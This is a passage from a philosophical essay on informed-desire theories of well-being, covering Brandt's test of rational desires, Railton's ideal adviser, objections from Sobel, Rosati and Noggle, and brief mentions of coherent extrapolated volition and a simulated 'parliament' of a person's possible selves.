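Much of this argument concerns how a person's good is defined. If Ruth's good is what her fully informed self would want, and there could be no such self, then either nothing is good for Ruth or the definition is wrong. Someone who uses informed desires only to *estimate* her good can accept far less than full information, just as forecasters can usefully predict the weather without tracking every molecule of air.

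In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, to guide an AI far more capable than people. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky explained "volition" with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A man chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense he wants box B.

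In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why someone might want an AI to work out people's wishes instead of following a list of rules. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any moral theory it is given, exactly and for ever. The genie might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one blissful experience if told to maximise pleasure, or painlessly kill everyone if told to minimise human suffering. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might find it easiest to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They conclude that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down reliably, and recommend theories of informed or idealised preference as a promising alternative.

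The diamond is an easy case because the man is wrong only about the means to something he wants. Ruth's choice is harder, and anyone who extrapolated her wishes would run into Sobel's objections. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson considered whether those objections were fatal. They thought that extrapolating humanity's wishes might require at least partly extrapolating each person's first, but that the procedure only had to discover with reasonable accuracy what was valuable for a person, not define it.

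They then described a way of doing this, adapted from a model the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for people unsure which moral theory is true. A computer simulates many versions of Ruth, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of them join a parliament, where they vote on what Ruth should do and trade votes with one another.

Each member of the parliament lives only one life, so no one's first kiss is spoiled by memories of other lives, and no one has to recover from amnesia. Sobel's discordant voices can settle their disagreements by voting. The parliament less obviously answers his further worry that an informed self might think the actual one better off dead, and Muehlhauser and Williamson did not claim that it did. They also noted that members who had each led one life might misjudge the others, and that if most of Ruth's possible paths drove her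 mad, choosing members at random would give mad members control. And if the simulations were accurate enough, they might be people with interests of their own.

Even a rough estimate has to be an estimate of something. If Ruth's good is how pleasant her life would be, it would make more sense to collect testimony from her simulated selves than to let them vote. If her good is what a single informed Ruth would want, the parliament is estimating the opinion of someone who, according to Rosati, may be impossible. Muehlhauser and Williamson could say that hearing the parliament's decision would help them learn what they valued, and that seems right. But it is easier to learn what the simulated selves think than to combine their views into one answer.

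### When Ruth's selves vote

Suppose the parliament has three members, a nun, a violinist and a farmer, and that each prefers the life she has led.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | Convent | Orchestra | Farm |
| Violinist | Orchestra | Farm | Convent |
| Farmer | Farm | Convent | Orchestra |

They vote on two lives at a time. The convent beats the orchestra by two votes to one, since the nun and the farmer both prefer it. The orchestra beats the farm by two to one. But the farm also beats the convent by two to one, so the majority goes round in a circle:

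*convent > orchestra > farm > convent*

Majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking, even though each member has one. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who discovered it.

If the chair holds a vote between two of the lives and then puts the winner against the third, the third life always wins. Starting with the convent and the orchestra leads to the farm, and starting with the farm and the convent leads to the orchestra, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines which life is chosen for Ruth.

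The result also depends on who votes. Suppose the programmers count a farm with sheep and a farm with cows as different lives, and add a second farmer with the same ranking as the first. The farm now beats the convent by three votes to one and ties with the orchestra. This makes it the only unbeaten life, even though nobody has learned anything new about farming.

Counting how strongly the members feel would break the circle. Say that they rate the three lives from 0 to 10:

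| | Nun | Violinist | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Orchestra | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Farm | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The orchestra wins, but only if a point means the same to all three women. If the farmer cares one and a half times as much about each of her points as the others do, the convent wins with 17.5, against 17 for the farm and 16 for the orchestra. If she cares twice as much, the farm wins with 22, against 20 for the convent and 16 for the orchestra. This is the old problem of comparing one person's marks out of ten with another's, and it remains even if we call all three women Ruth.

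Trading can do better if it leads the members to a compromise. Perhaps Ruth could teach the violin in a village, keep a few sheep and go to church every morning. If all three members ranked this life second, just below their own, it would beat each of the others by two votes to one. That is encouraging for someone who only wants an estimate, and real people often reach similar compromises. But none of the members would have led this life, so the programmers should probably simulate a fourth Ruth to find out what it was like.

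A person's preference between two lives can mislead even if she would have the same preference in both. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that incoherence threatens if a person's preferences determine what is better for her while her desires determine what is good for her. In an invented case, Ruth could become a teacher or a politician, and each life gets a positive score if she would like it and a negative score if she would dislike it. As a teacher, she would give teaching +2 and politics +5. Politics would make her gloomier about everything, so as a politician she would give politics −2 and teaching −5. She would prefer politics in either life, but she would like her life as a teacher and dislike her life as a politician.

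Both selves prefer politics to teaching by the same three points. But Ruth will like her life if she teaches and dislike it if she goes into politics. Judged by her desires, teaching is good for her and politics is bad, yet her preferences rank politics higher. A parliament of these two selves would therefore vote unanimously for the life she would dislike.

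## Desires the test keeps or removes wrongly

Ruth could go into politics, dislike it, and so learn that her simulated selves had advised her badly. A mistake in Brandt's test would be harder to find, because if a rational desire is one that survives exposure to the facts or arises from it, nobody can check the results against a separate list of rational desires. Critics have still found results that look wrong. Some desires that seem to need correcting survive, while others disappear or arise even though the person has not learned that she was mistaken about anything.

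### Cravings that facts don't reach

Brandt himself noticed that people learn some desires so firmly when they are young that nothing will extinguish them. He wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational" (p. 113). He said this might surprise readers, but he kept the definition.

Sennett thinks Brandt should have worried more about irrational desires that survive the test. He gives the examples of a man who eats compulsively though he is fully aware of the danger to his health, and another who keeps drinking after his family has left him and he has lost his job and his friends. A vivid presentation of the facts seems unlikely to add much to what the second man has already experienced. If both desires survive, they are rational in Brandt's sense, but Sennett regards them as textbook cases of irrationality.

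A defender could say that the alcoholic has not really taken in the facts. Sennett calls this speculation at best and question-begging at worst. It certainly begs the question if the only evidence is that he still wants a drink, because then no desire we disapprove of could ever pass. But there might be other evidence, since he may be unable to say what drinking will do to him, or may talk about the damage to his liver as if it were happening to someone else. Some alcoholics would fail such a check, but others have watched a parent die of drink, fully understand what is happening to them, and still crave alcohol.

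In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper shows that Brandt's rule about relevance makes the problem worse, because the more a desire resists information, the fewer facts count as relevant to it. She imagines someone who wants to drink themselves into oblivion and reads medical articles about what alcohol does to the liver and life expectancy. If the articles don't change the desire, they are irrelevant to it under Brandt's rule, so a friend cannot complain that the drinker is ignoring relevant information.

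Brandt's better answer is that a rational desire need not lead to a rational act. Hubin (1991) explains in *Irrational Desires* that Brandt calls an act fully rational if the person would perform it with the best information he could have and only rational desires. The alcoholic also wants his family back. If he wants that more than he wants to drink, and drinking will prevent it, then drinking is not fully rational even though the craving is. But if the craving outweighs everything else he wants, Brandt has to call the drinking fully rational too.

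Noah Lemos, another critic Sennett quotes, doubted that vividly considering the facts would remove every intense craving. He also doubted that freedom from cravings has much to do with acting rationally. The second doubt helps Brandt somewhat, since a man who badly wants whisky but orders tea is acting sensibly.

### Stronger treatment

Norman Daniels, also quoted by Sennett, thought Brandt's procedure was too weak. It allows no expert therapist, drugs, rewards or punishments, so some mistaken desires will survive it. Daniels understood why Brandt excluded these methods, but suggested a compromise of using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken.

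We would then have to know which desires are clearly mistaken before treating them, and sometimes we do. Suppose the woman who was once bitten by a dog has spent months going over the facts about other dogs and still crosses the road to avoid them. Her fear fits one of Brandt's four kinds of mistaken desire, so a doctor who gave her a drug for it would not be guessing. But the doctor would know from the fear's history that it was mistaken, and the drug would only remove it. On this view, a desire can be irrational because of how someone acquired it, whether or not anything can remove it. The view is reasonable, but it isn't Brandt's, and it needs an exception for people who acquire a desire foolishly and later find good reasons for it. It also gives no clear answer about the alcoholic, who may never have believed anything false about drink.

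The alcoholic may want to stop wanting to drink, but that may not be enough to show that his desire to drink is the one that needs correcting. *Wanting to Want* describes a heroin addict who finds her desire upsetting and may go into rehab to be rid of it. It also describes a gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong, and who is repelled by his desire for a friend and desperately wants not to have it. Few people now would conclude that his desire for his friend is the one that needs correcting. One reader who commented on the piece was bothered that they couldn't see how to tell the two cases apart.

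Brandt's test does rather well here, because each of them can apply it to the wish to be rid of the desire. Facts about addiction would probably strengthen the woman's wish. The man's wish rests on what other people taught him, and it might fade if he thought in detail about how gay couples actually live. But if he learned his disgust early enough, it could survive however often he rehearsed those facts, and Brandt would have to call it rational. This seems more worrying than the alcoholic's craving, because the test was supposed to be good at exposing inherited prejudice.

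### Counting blades of grass

The alcoholic's craving is both stubborn and ruinous, so it is hard to tell which trait we object to. An example from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* separates the two. An intelligent man earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, and his only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, perhaps that the man acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, Rawls accepts that a life arranged around it is good for him.

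The grass counter would presumably pass Brandt's test, since he knows that the grass will grow back and that nobody needs the totals. Anyone who thinks he is wasting his life has to name a fact he has overlooked, and it is hard to think of one.

Richard Norman, borrowing a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, considered someone who wants just a saucer of mud. He argued that this desire is unintelligible and gives no reason to act, unless we can describe it as a desire for something more, such as enjoying the smell. Hubin replies that Norman confuses whether we understand a desire with whether it gives a reason to act. If a woman wants the mud because it reminds her of her land, we understand her. If she wants it for no further reason, we may not understand her, but she still has a reason to get some. Nobody can give a further reason for a basic desire, including the desire to avoid pain, which we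 find easier to understand because almost everyone has it.

If the grass counter's desire is acceptable, a desire is not faulty just because facts cannot change it. The alcoholic's craving is bad mostly because of what it does to the rest of his life. Hubin allows for this criticism when he says that wanting to watch the late show every night might be irrational if it got in the way of things that mattered more to the viewer. Similarly, the alcoholic's other desires give him an excellent reason to get rid of his craving. This explains most of what is troubling in Sennett's two cases without implying that Brandt's verdict on the craving itself is mistaken. The explanation does not apply to an alcoholic who has stopped caring about anything except drink.

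### Disgust and temptation

The test can also remove desires wrongly. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner, when the desire would not survive repeated, vivid thoughts of where tripe comes from. A man who likes tripe may have known since he was a boy that it is the lining of a cow's stomach, and he is not wrong about how it tastes or whether it is safe to eat. Hubin sees no reason why such squeamishness should count against having it for dinner.

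In another of Hubin's examples, a woman wants to spend her life with a man but would not if she knew every thought he had ever had, which she never will. Brandt can set this case aside because no science of his time could have supplied the information, but accounts that require full information, like Railton's, cannot. Egonsson (2006), in *Hypotetiska preferenser*, asks more generally why anyone should drop a preference because they would lack it in a situation they are not in.

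Some of these desires are lost because the person rehearses only one side of the facts, like the man who kept picturing chewed food at dinner. Hubin mentions someone whose wish for children would not survive repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, and adds that there are also things to be said for having children. The man with the tripe could likewise remind himself of the onions and the broth, but once he is disgusted, those thoughts may disgust him too.

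Vivid thoughts can also create desires. Allan Gibbard, whom Shemmer lists among the critics of full-information views, raised difficulties about temptation as well as disgust in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Suppose a hotel porter has keys to all the rooms but has never wanted to look through the guests' luggage. He then pictures in detail the letters, diaries and photographs in the suitcases upstairs, and soon he longs to read them. He has learned nothing new, since he always knew that people travel with private things. He should also picture the guests' distress, which would end the longing in many porters. If it does not end his, his new desire is rational on Brandt's 1979 definition, because the procedure produced it.

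Shemmer describes a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that is reasonable given the information but not required by it. Someone else could know the same facts and remain an unbeliever without making a mistake. Brandt's definition does not distinguish desires that the facts require from desires that they happen to cause.

According to Hubin, Brandt asks whether a desire *would* survive the facts when he ought to ask whether it *should*. An investor wants to buy shares in Megamotors, not knowing that they are about to crash. She would lose the desire if she knew, and she should, because her aim is to make money. Hubin treats skydiving the same way. A woman who learned that she would enjoy it might come to want to do it, but she already had a reason to, because she wanted pleasure and skydiving would give it to her.

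The pineapple example may work this way too. If so, in some of the most appealing examples of informed desire, the facts connect a new desire to an old one without changing the old one. The taste for tripe has no further desire behind it that the facts could connect with.

A simple way to look for the difference is to ask the person what she got wrong. The investor can say she thought the shares would go up. The man who has gone off tripe can't name a mistake, because he never had a false belief about where tripe comes from.

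Brandt's later list of defects, in the abstract that Fehige and Wessels print, counts a change as rational criticism only if it comes from reflecting on one of seven defects. This does not exclude the man's case, because one of the seven is overlooking unpleasant facts about the object, and he could say that he had been overlooking the cow's stomach every time he sat down to eat. To exclude it, Brandt would have to say which unpleasant facts a person is entitled to overlook, and he could hardly do that without a value judgment.

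### Pills and conditioning

Suppose a doctor gave the man a pill that ended his liking for tripe. Nobody would think the pill had shown that the liking was irrational. Sennett asks, in effect, why vivid facts should be any different. Drugs, psychoanalysis, behaviour modification and classical conditioning all change desires. If a desire's response to facts shows that it is open to reason, a behaviourist could say that its response to conditioning shows that it is a conditioned response, and someone who treats patients with drugs could say that it is really a matter of neurons.

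The existence of such pills does not prove much by itself, since drugs can also change beliefs, and beliefs should still be based on evidence. Sennett recognizes this and replies that we can explain the difference between drugs and evidence in the case of beliefs, because drugs disrupt the normal way people form and revise them. He knows of no argument that cognitive psychotherapy leaves the normal formation of desires intact. This is a good reply, because people do not ordinarily come to like or dislike a food by picturing a cow's stomach forty times before dinner.

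One could at least check whether the belief is affecting the desire by taking the belief away. If the investor hears that the report of a crash was false, she will want the shares after all. The man could be told that tonight's tripe is an imitation containing only mushrooms. If it still turns his stomach, his belief about cows is no longer what keeps him from eating, and the rehearsals have acted on him much as the pill would. The chocolate experiments suggest that this could easily happen, since the women still wanted chocolate in front of a box they knew was empty.

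If his appetite comes back, the rehearsals did work through his beliefs, unlike a pill. But that would not show that he had been wrong to like tripe, because his disgust could depend on believing that the food is stomach and still be mere squeamishness.

### A third category

Sennett's division of desires into irrational, rational and non-rational changes some of these verdicts. In the table, "the facts" are the ones the person rehearses, and each desire responds as it did in the examples above.

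| Desire | What the facts do to it | Brandt | Sennett's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drink | Nothing | Rational | Non-rational |
| To count grass | Nothing | Rational | Non-rational |
| To eat tripe | Remove it | Irrational | Irrational |
| To search the luggage | Create it | Rational | Rational |

The third category changes only the first two rows, not the tripe or luggage cases. Both schemes classify a desire by how the facts affect it, regardless of whether they should affect it that way.

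The division also has an odd consequence for people who are already well informed. Suppose a doctor has thought for thirty years about what medicine is like, and her desire to practise it has grown stronger as a result. More rehearsal would now have no effect, so her desire is classed as non-rational, along with the craving that facts never affected. To avoid this, we would have to ask how the facts have already changed her desire as well as how they would change it next. Sennett quotes another remark of Brandt's, which implies that a desire is rational once facts and logic have changed it as far as they can. The doctor's desire would then count as rational, but so would the alcoholic's if facts and logic cannot change it at all.

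Sennett draws a more drastic conclusion from Brandt's 1969–70 address, where "rational" means only "not irrational". If a desire can be neither rational nor irrational, every desire that isn't irrational may fall into that third category, leaving no rational desires at all. The test would still show which desires to give up, but that isn't enough for Brandt, who wanted "rationally desired" to replace "good". If the most we can say for a desire is that it is not irrational, we can say no more for wanting to cure malaria than for wanting to count blades of grass.

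### Whether a definition can be wrong

Brandt could defend all these verdicts by pointing out that he was proposing a reforming definition, which was not meant to match exactly what other people call irrational. Zoologists could likewise decide that whales were not fish even though sailors disagreed. Lemos complained that Brandt's definitions count some desires as irrational that we naturally think rational, and vice versa, but this is no objection if it only reports how people use the word.

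Still, the zoologists could say what their reform gained. Brandt's aim was to criticise desires with facts and logic, and by that standard it is worse to remove a desire wrongly than to keep one wrongly. If no fact can affect the grass counter's desire, this kind of criticism does not apply to it, and Brandt's mistake is at most to call the desire "rational", which is too flattering. But when the man loses his taste for tripe, Brandt's definition wrongly implies that there was something to criticise. We can object to this without disputing Brandt's aim.

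It is less clear whether anyone can call the test's answer *wrong*. On the elite reading described in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a desire survives because the person recognises that it is rational, so the test could misidentify which desires are rational. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* mentions a similar view about welfare, that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are good judges of it. On that view, a preference can clearly mislead someone about what is good for them.

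Brandt accepts the democratic reading, on which a desire is rational because it survives the test. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, most philosophers who appeal to idealised responses likewise think the response constitutes the normative fact rather than tracking an independent one. David Enoch asks why, in that case, they idealise at all. A critic who says Brandt's test missed a fact about which desires are rational must first reject his account of what makes them rational.

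Some critics rely on a further standard. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future as most of us do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Vividly imagining the agony might remove this indifference. If it doesn't, Brandt has to count the indifference as rational. Parfit thinks it is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

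Most people will agree with Parfit that the man's pattern of concern is arbitrary, but Hubin replies that it is not arbitrary from the man's own point of view. Hubin says we can easily make up a standard that condemns any given set of desires, so Parfit would have to show that reason requires everyone to accept his. This is hard to show, and Hubin demands the same of Brandt's test. A man who wants to eat the tripe in front of him may not care at all whether he would still want it after thinking about a cow forty times.

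## When the informed self wants something different

The man with the tripe could add that his informed self, who has lost the taste for it, is someone else. The informed self should order the fish because he can't enjoy tripe, but the man himself will enjoy it.

Information changes the person who takes it in. On any full-information account, the informed self may therefore want things that suit her but not the actual self, whose good the account should describe.

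### Nothing left to learn

The problem is clearest when the person needs information. Suppose a woman is about to buy a house and needs to hire a surveyor because she doesn't know whether the roof is sound. Her informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to hire one. If the woman's good is whatever she would want for herself with full information, then hiring a surveyor is not good for her, even though she needs one.

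Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Shope found versions of it in many areas of philosophy, and Robert Johnson later raised it against theories of reasons for action. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, explains that people commit it when they overlook a conflict between a thing and the conditional that defines it. Here the conditional is "if she had full information, she would want to hire a surveyor". Full information would remove her ignorance, which is her reason for hiring a surveyor. The conditional is therefore false, but that doesn't settle whether she should hire one now, without that information.

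Other shortcomings produce the same result. Someone who reasons badly might benefit from a course in logic, which a perfectly rational version of him would find useless. Sobel's example is a food that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. The informed self already knows the taste and doesn't want any, while the actual self has a good reason to try it.

Brandt's definition has similar trouble with curiosity. Suppose a boy wants to know, for its own sake, how far away the moon is. The distance is available information, and under Brandt's rule it is relevant because learning it would affect the desire. Once the boy learns it, he no longer wants to find out, so his curiosity fails the test and counts as irrational. Brandt could make an exception for desires that end because they are satisfied, but his definition doesn't contain one.

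### Taking advice instead of following an example

Railton avoided the fallacy by changing the question. Slightly simplified, his account is:

*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want herself to seek X if she were to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances.*

A+ has no use for more information, because she already has all of it. But she can see that if she were in A's place, with A's ignorance, she would want to look for more. So hiring the surveyor is good for the woman after all.

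Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, can see that Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and would also help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also takes into account how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. He might conclude that in Lonnie's place he would want to drink clear fluids rather than milk, and if so, the fluids are good for Lonnie.

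The example shows how the account works, but it is an easy case. As Zhuang points out, the fluids are only a means to health. Lonnie and his adviser both want him to feel better, so they disagree only about what he should drink.

Michael Smith made a similar distinction for reasons for action, using an example that Tubert (2016) retells in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. A woman loses a squash match so badly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake hands. On the exemplar model, she has a reason to do what her rational self would do, so she should walk over too. But she is so angry that she will hit her opponent once she is close enough. On the adviser model, she has a reason to do what her rational self would want her to do while she is angry, which is to leave the court and cool down.

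An adviser also needs a motive to give good advice. If A+ were another person, she might not care what happened to A. As one remedy, *ideal agent theories* (2004) proposes imagining that A herself gains full powers of thought while time stands still. She knows that she will turn back into her old self as soon as she decides, and will then have to live with her own advice.

### Which desires the adviser accepts

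The adviser has to take account of A's psychology without accepting all of it. In one of Tubert's examples, Irina has a craving for pickles, which gives her a reason to eat some, while John has no craving and probably no such reason. But Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, even though he wants to. Tubert distinguishes these cases by whether the desire depends on another desire through reasoning. The man wants what is in the glass because he wants a gin and tonic, so the adviser can correct him. Irina's craving depends on no other desire, so the adviser treats it as part of her circumstances.

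This is close to the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic desires, and it gives the adviser much less to do than Brandt's procedure would. If the man wants condensed milk for its own sake, she can't correct the craving and can only advise him on what to do given that he has it. This limit matters little for a theory of reasons, because the craving supplies just one reason and his other desires may easily outweigh it. But accepting every intrinsic desire in a theory of well-being would mean abandoning the idea that facts can show some of them to be mistaken.

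Sobel raised a different problem, using the example of a food that people want to taste only once. Someone who has never tried it has a reason to, but doesn't know the taste. Her informed self would already know the taste and so would no longer have that reason. He concluded that there may be no version of the person who both has the reason and can act on it. Robertson replies that the person's reason is that the food is worth trying once and she has never tried it, not the taste itself. She can know this before her first bite, and it can move her. Robertson also doubts that an adviser must know everything, since recognising that someone is ignorant may be enough. For example, a friend who knows nothing about roofs can still tell the woman to hire a surveyor.

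It is harder to be sure that the adviser can keep her own desires out of her advice. Railton admits that this may be psychologically impossible. He compares the problem to how asking people about their preferences can change the preferences they express, and thinks we would need a theory of such interference before trusting the results. We can study a questionnaire's effect by varying its wording, but we can't test A+ this way because we can't interview her.

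### An adviser who would rather be dead

Sobel's most alarming objection in 1994 was that the informed self, acting as adviser, might think the actual self would be better off dead. The informed self understands far more than any ordinary person, so she might see a return to ordinary life as we would see an accident that left us with severe brain damage, and think such a life not worth having. Sobel's complaint was that she could reach this verdict by comparing an ordinary life with her own, even when the ordinary life was perfectly good. He did not assume that advice to die is always bad.

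Telling the adviser that she is about to turn back into A gives her a reason to care about A, but it may also make this problem worse, because she now faces the loss herself.

Yudkowsky traced the objection to people's known tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they already stand. A loss typically feels two to two and a half times as bad as an equal gain feels good. These judgments can produce circular preferences, so anyone who extrapolated a person's wishes would have to replace them with consistent judgments of outcomes anyway. The adviser would then no longer see an ordinary life as a loss compared with her own. If she also accurately understood how the actual self would react, she could see that modest improvements would bring that self great joy.

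This is a good correction, but loss aversion alone does not produce Sobel's result. Suppose that being dead counts as 0, the actual self's life as 20 and the informed self's as 100, and that losses count 2.25 times. For someone at 100:

*ordinary life: −80 × 2.25 = −180*

*death: −100 × 2.25 = −225*

Ordinary life looks dreadful to the informed adviser, but death still looks worse. She prefers death only if she counts ordinary life as a loss and forgets to count death as one too, which she might well do if she thinks of death as simply the end of her troubles.

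The case is harder for Yudkowsky if the informed self's standards have changed. She might now care only about things that a mind like hers can do, and rate every ordinary life at −5. She would then consistently rank death higher, so making her judgments consistent wouldn't change her advice. We could rule this out only by requiring her to keep the actual self's values, but a full-information account was meant to let information change those.

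She might instead advise the actual self to become like her. That would be better advice if anyone knew how to follow it.

We do sometimes trust people to decide for a self who understands far less than they do. The patients who watched the film about dementia were choosing care for such a later self, and it seems right for doctors to take their choices seriously. But someone with advanced dementia can no longer weigh that decision and disagree, whereas the actual self Sobel describes can, and she may be enjoying her life and looking forward to the weekend.

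### Whether the actual self would care

Rosati argued that someone's good must connect with what she cares about, and that full-information accounts break this connection. Her example, as Norlin reports it, is someone like the obtuse man who tells his friends their faults over dinner. His informed self sympathizes with the friends and so wants him to stop. But he doesn't mind making them uncomfortable, and he may not mind that a more sympathetic version of himself would. Rosati thinks he has no more reason to obey that self than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to.

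The adviser model does not solve this problem. It changes the question we ask the informed self, but she still answers it using her own concerns.

Rosati's requirement involves a second, more modest idealisation. It asks whether Walter would care that his fully informed self would want him to stop, if he were considering this under "ordinary optimal conditions", free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. If he wouldn't care, that self's wish can't show what is good for him. Walter might actually be in these conditions after a good night's sleep and a frank conversation, so he would have trouble dismissing their results as somebody else's opinion.

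The philosopher Mark Johnston put the challenge more bluntly, saying that someone who hears what an ideal observer would value can answer "So what?" without showing contempt for reason. Noggle quotes the passage in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*.

Railton has an answer for people who are already in doubt. When we wonder whether something we want is really good for us, we usually suspect that we don't know enough or haven't thought clearly. Learning that, with full information, we would still want ourselves to want it should ease that worry, and learning the opposite should increase it. This describes the woman buying the house well, but not Walter, who has no doubts about what he wants.

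Railton could add that the adviser is only a device. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, his tastes and the drinks he can get, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for him because of those facts. Noggle considers a similar reply, that the ideal observer is just a metaphor, and objects that a person's good would still depend partly on the desires of imaginary people quite unlike her. Both seem right about their own cases. Lonnie's adviser wants what Lonnie wants and knows more about how to get it, so we could replace him with a list of the facts. We couldn't do the same with Walter's adviser, because the advice depended on sympathy for Walter's friends as well as on the facts.

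Sarch (2011) questions Rosati's starting point, the view that something can make a person's life intrinsically better only if she is capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If Sarch is right, Walter might be missing something good that he could never care about. But the view could still be true even if those arguments fail, and many people will find it plausible without any argument.

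Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information by arguing that it changes a person's motives in beneficial ways. That would be a strong reply if we could say what makes the changes beneficial. If they are beneficial because the informed self approves of them, Walter can say "So what?" again. If some other standard makes them beneficial, then the account relies on that standard where it was supposed to rely on informed desires.

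Beaulieu is more persuasive about personal ideals. Rosati thought a full-information account identifies people with their current motives, and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu suggests counting a person's ideals among those motives. If Walter has sometimes wished he were kinder, his adviser is appealing to something he already cares about, even if he seldom acts on it.

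### A brain the size of a galaxy

Walter can at least understand what his adviser wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that people could always understand what their informed selves want, because a human brain could not hold anything like full information. He imagines an informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns among tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that Carlsmith has no concept for. The being can only say that what they compute is a little like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and is probably not conscious.

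Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

The being may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith can't appreciate, or its values may have gone astray while its brain was growing. He can't tell which from his own point of view. We often follow medical advice we don't understand, but doctors share our aim of getting well, and we can see whether their patients recover. Carlsmith doesn't know whether the being shares his aims, and he couldn't recognise success.

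The adviser model helps somewhat, because Carlsmith's being has described only what it values itself. If he asked what it would want for a creature like him, it might recommend the puppies. But it might still recommend the light, and then he would be no better off.

Carlsmith also imagines giving a dog a brain like this. If we had to decide whether to put down an old dog, it would be strange to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had once been a dog. We would find out all we could about the dog, including whether it was in pain, whether it still enjoyed its food and how long it was likely to live, but we would not ask what it would want if it had that information itself.

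In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle shows how a series of reasonable steps leads to an ideal observer who has to consider every life from the point of view of everyone the person could become. A man wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do a certain job, so we correct the false belief. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic, so we count desires she would have without the false belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we add missing information. Someone else would love opera but has to hear some first, so we add experience. Some tastes take training, and a shy man might enjoy being a comedian if he were less shy, so we add education and change personalities. The observer then has to consider all these points of view to avoid favouring one personality over another.

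Noggle traces the problem to a comparison with knowledge. We rightly try to remove personal quirks from our beliefs, since what is true for one person is true for another. But a person's good is particular to her, and an observer who has removed everything particular about her point of view may also have removed what made that good hers.

### Butter pecan and the army

The alienation objection is that a verdict about a person's good can be foreign to her. Enoch, who asks why anyone should idealise desires at all, argues that Railton's requirement that a person's good suit her applies to her as she actually is, not to her ideal adviser. Sobel replies that an unfamiliar good need not be alien. If he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, then it suits him now, even though he has no desire for it. Parents rely on this when they tell a child to try something because she might like it.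 Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires one would form after hearing the answer seemed threateningly alien.

This is convincing for food. The person who tries butter pecan can enjoy it without changing her personality or giving up anything she cares about, and she will soon know from her own pleasure whether the verdict was right.

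The same reply works less well for the things people care about most. Robertson retells Williams's case of Owen Wingrave, who comes from a long line of soldiers but has no desire to join the army. Suppose he thinks war is barbaric, but if he vividly imagined life in a regiment, the comradeship would make him want to be a soldier. His family could then tell him to try the army because he might like it. But he could come to like it only by ceasing to mind war's barbarity, and he would see that as another reason to stay away.

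Asking contented soldiers wouldn't help Owen either. A visitor trusts locals about restaurants because she expects to share their tastes. The soldiers can tell Owen that the army suits people who have made their peace with killing, but he hasn't.

Noggle proposes separating the central concerns that make someone who she is from her peripheral ones. This distinction fits the two cases well. Information can change a person's taste in ice cream without casting doubt on whose good we are describing, but if it changed Owen's view of war, that doubt would be harder to avoid.

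But we can't protect every central concern from the facts. The gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong may hold that conviction as deeply as Owen holds his. If it faded when he learned how gay couples live, few of us would say his informed self had betrayed him. He could explain afterwards what he had got wrong about their lives, whereas Owen, once won over by the comradeship, could not name any mistake he had made about war.

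Many cases fall between the ice cream and army examples. Zhuang imagines that David, who is miserable in a foreign country, doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. His informed self loves music and wants him to go. Zhuang thinks it counter-intuitive to call the festival good for David if he has no feeling for music now. But whether it is good for him depends on how the actual David would respond to it. If he would enjoy it from the first song, the case is like the butter pecan ice cream. If his informed self enjoys music only after years of listening that David hasn't done, David would be bored. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that his informed self loves music.

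### Three verdicts on Walter

We can compare the versions by adding details to Walter's case. He enjoys being candid and hates eating alone. Two of his friends have stopped coming to dinner because of his remarks, but he assumes they are busy. His informed self knows the real reason and feels what the friends feel.

Walter could spend his evenings listening to his friends' troubles, make it a rule to ask people whether they want his opinion before he criticises them, or try to become more sympathetic, perhaps by taking acting classes. Rosati's requirement is a condition an account has to meet, not a complete account, so the last column applies it to the adviser's verdicts.

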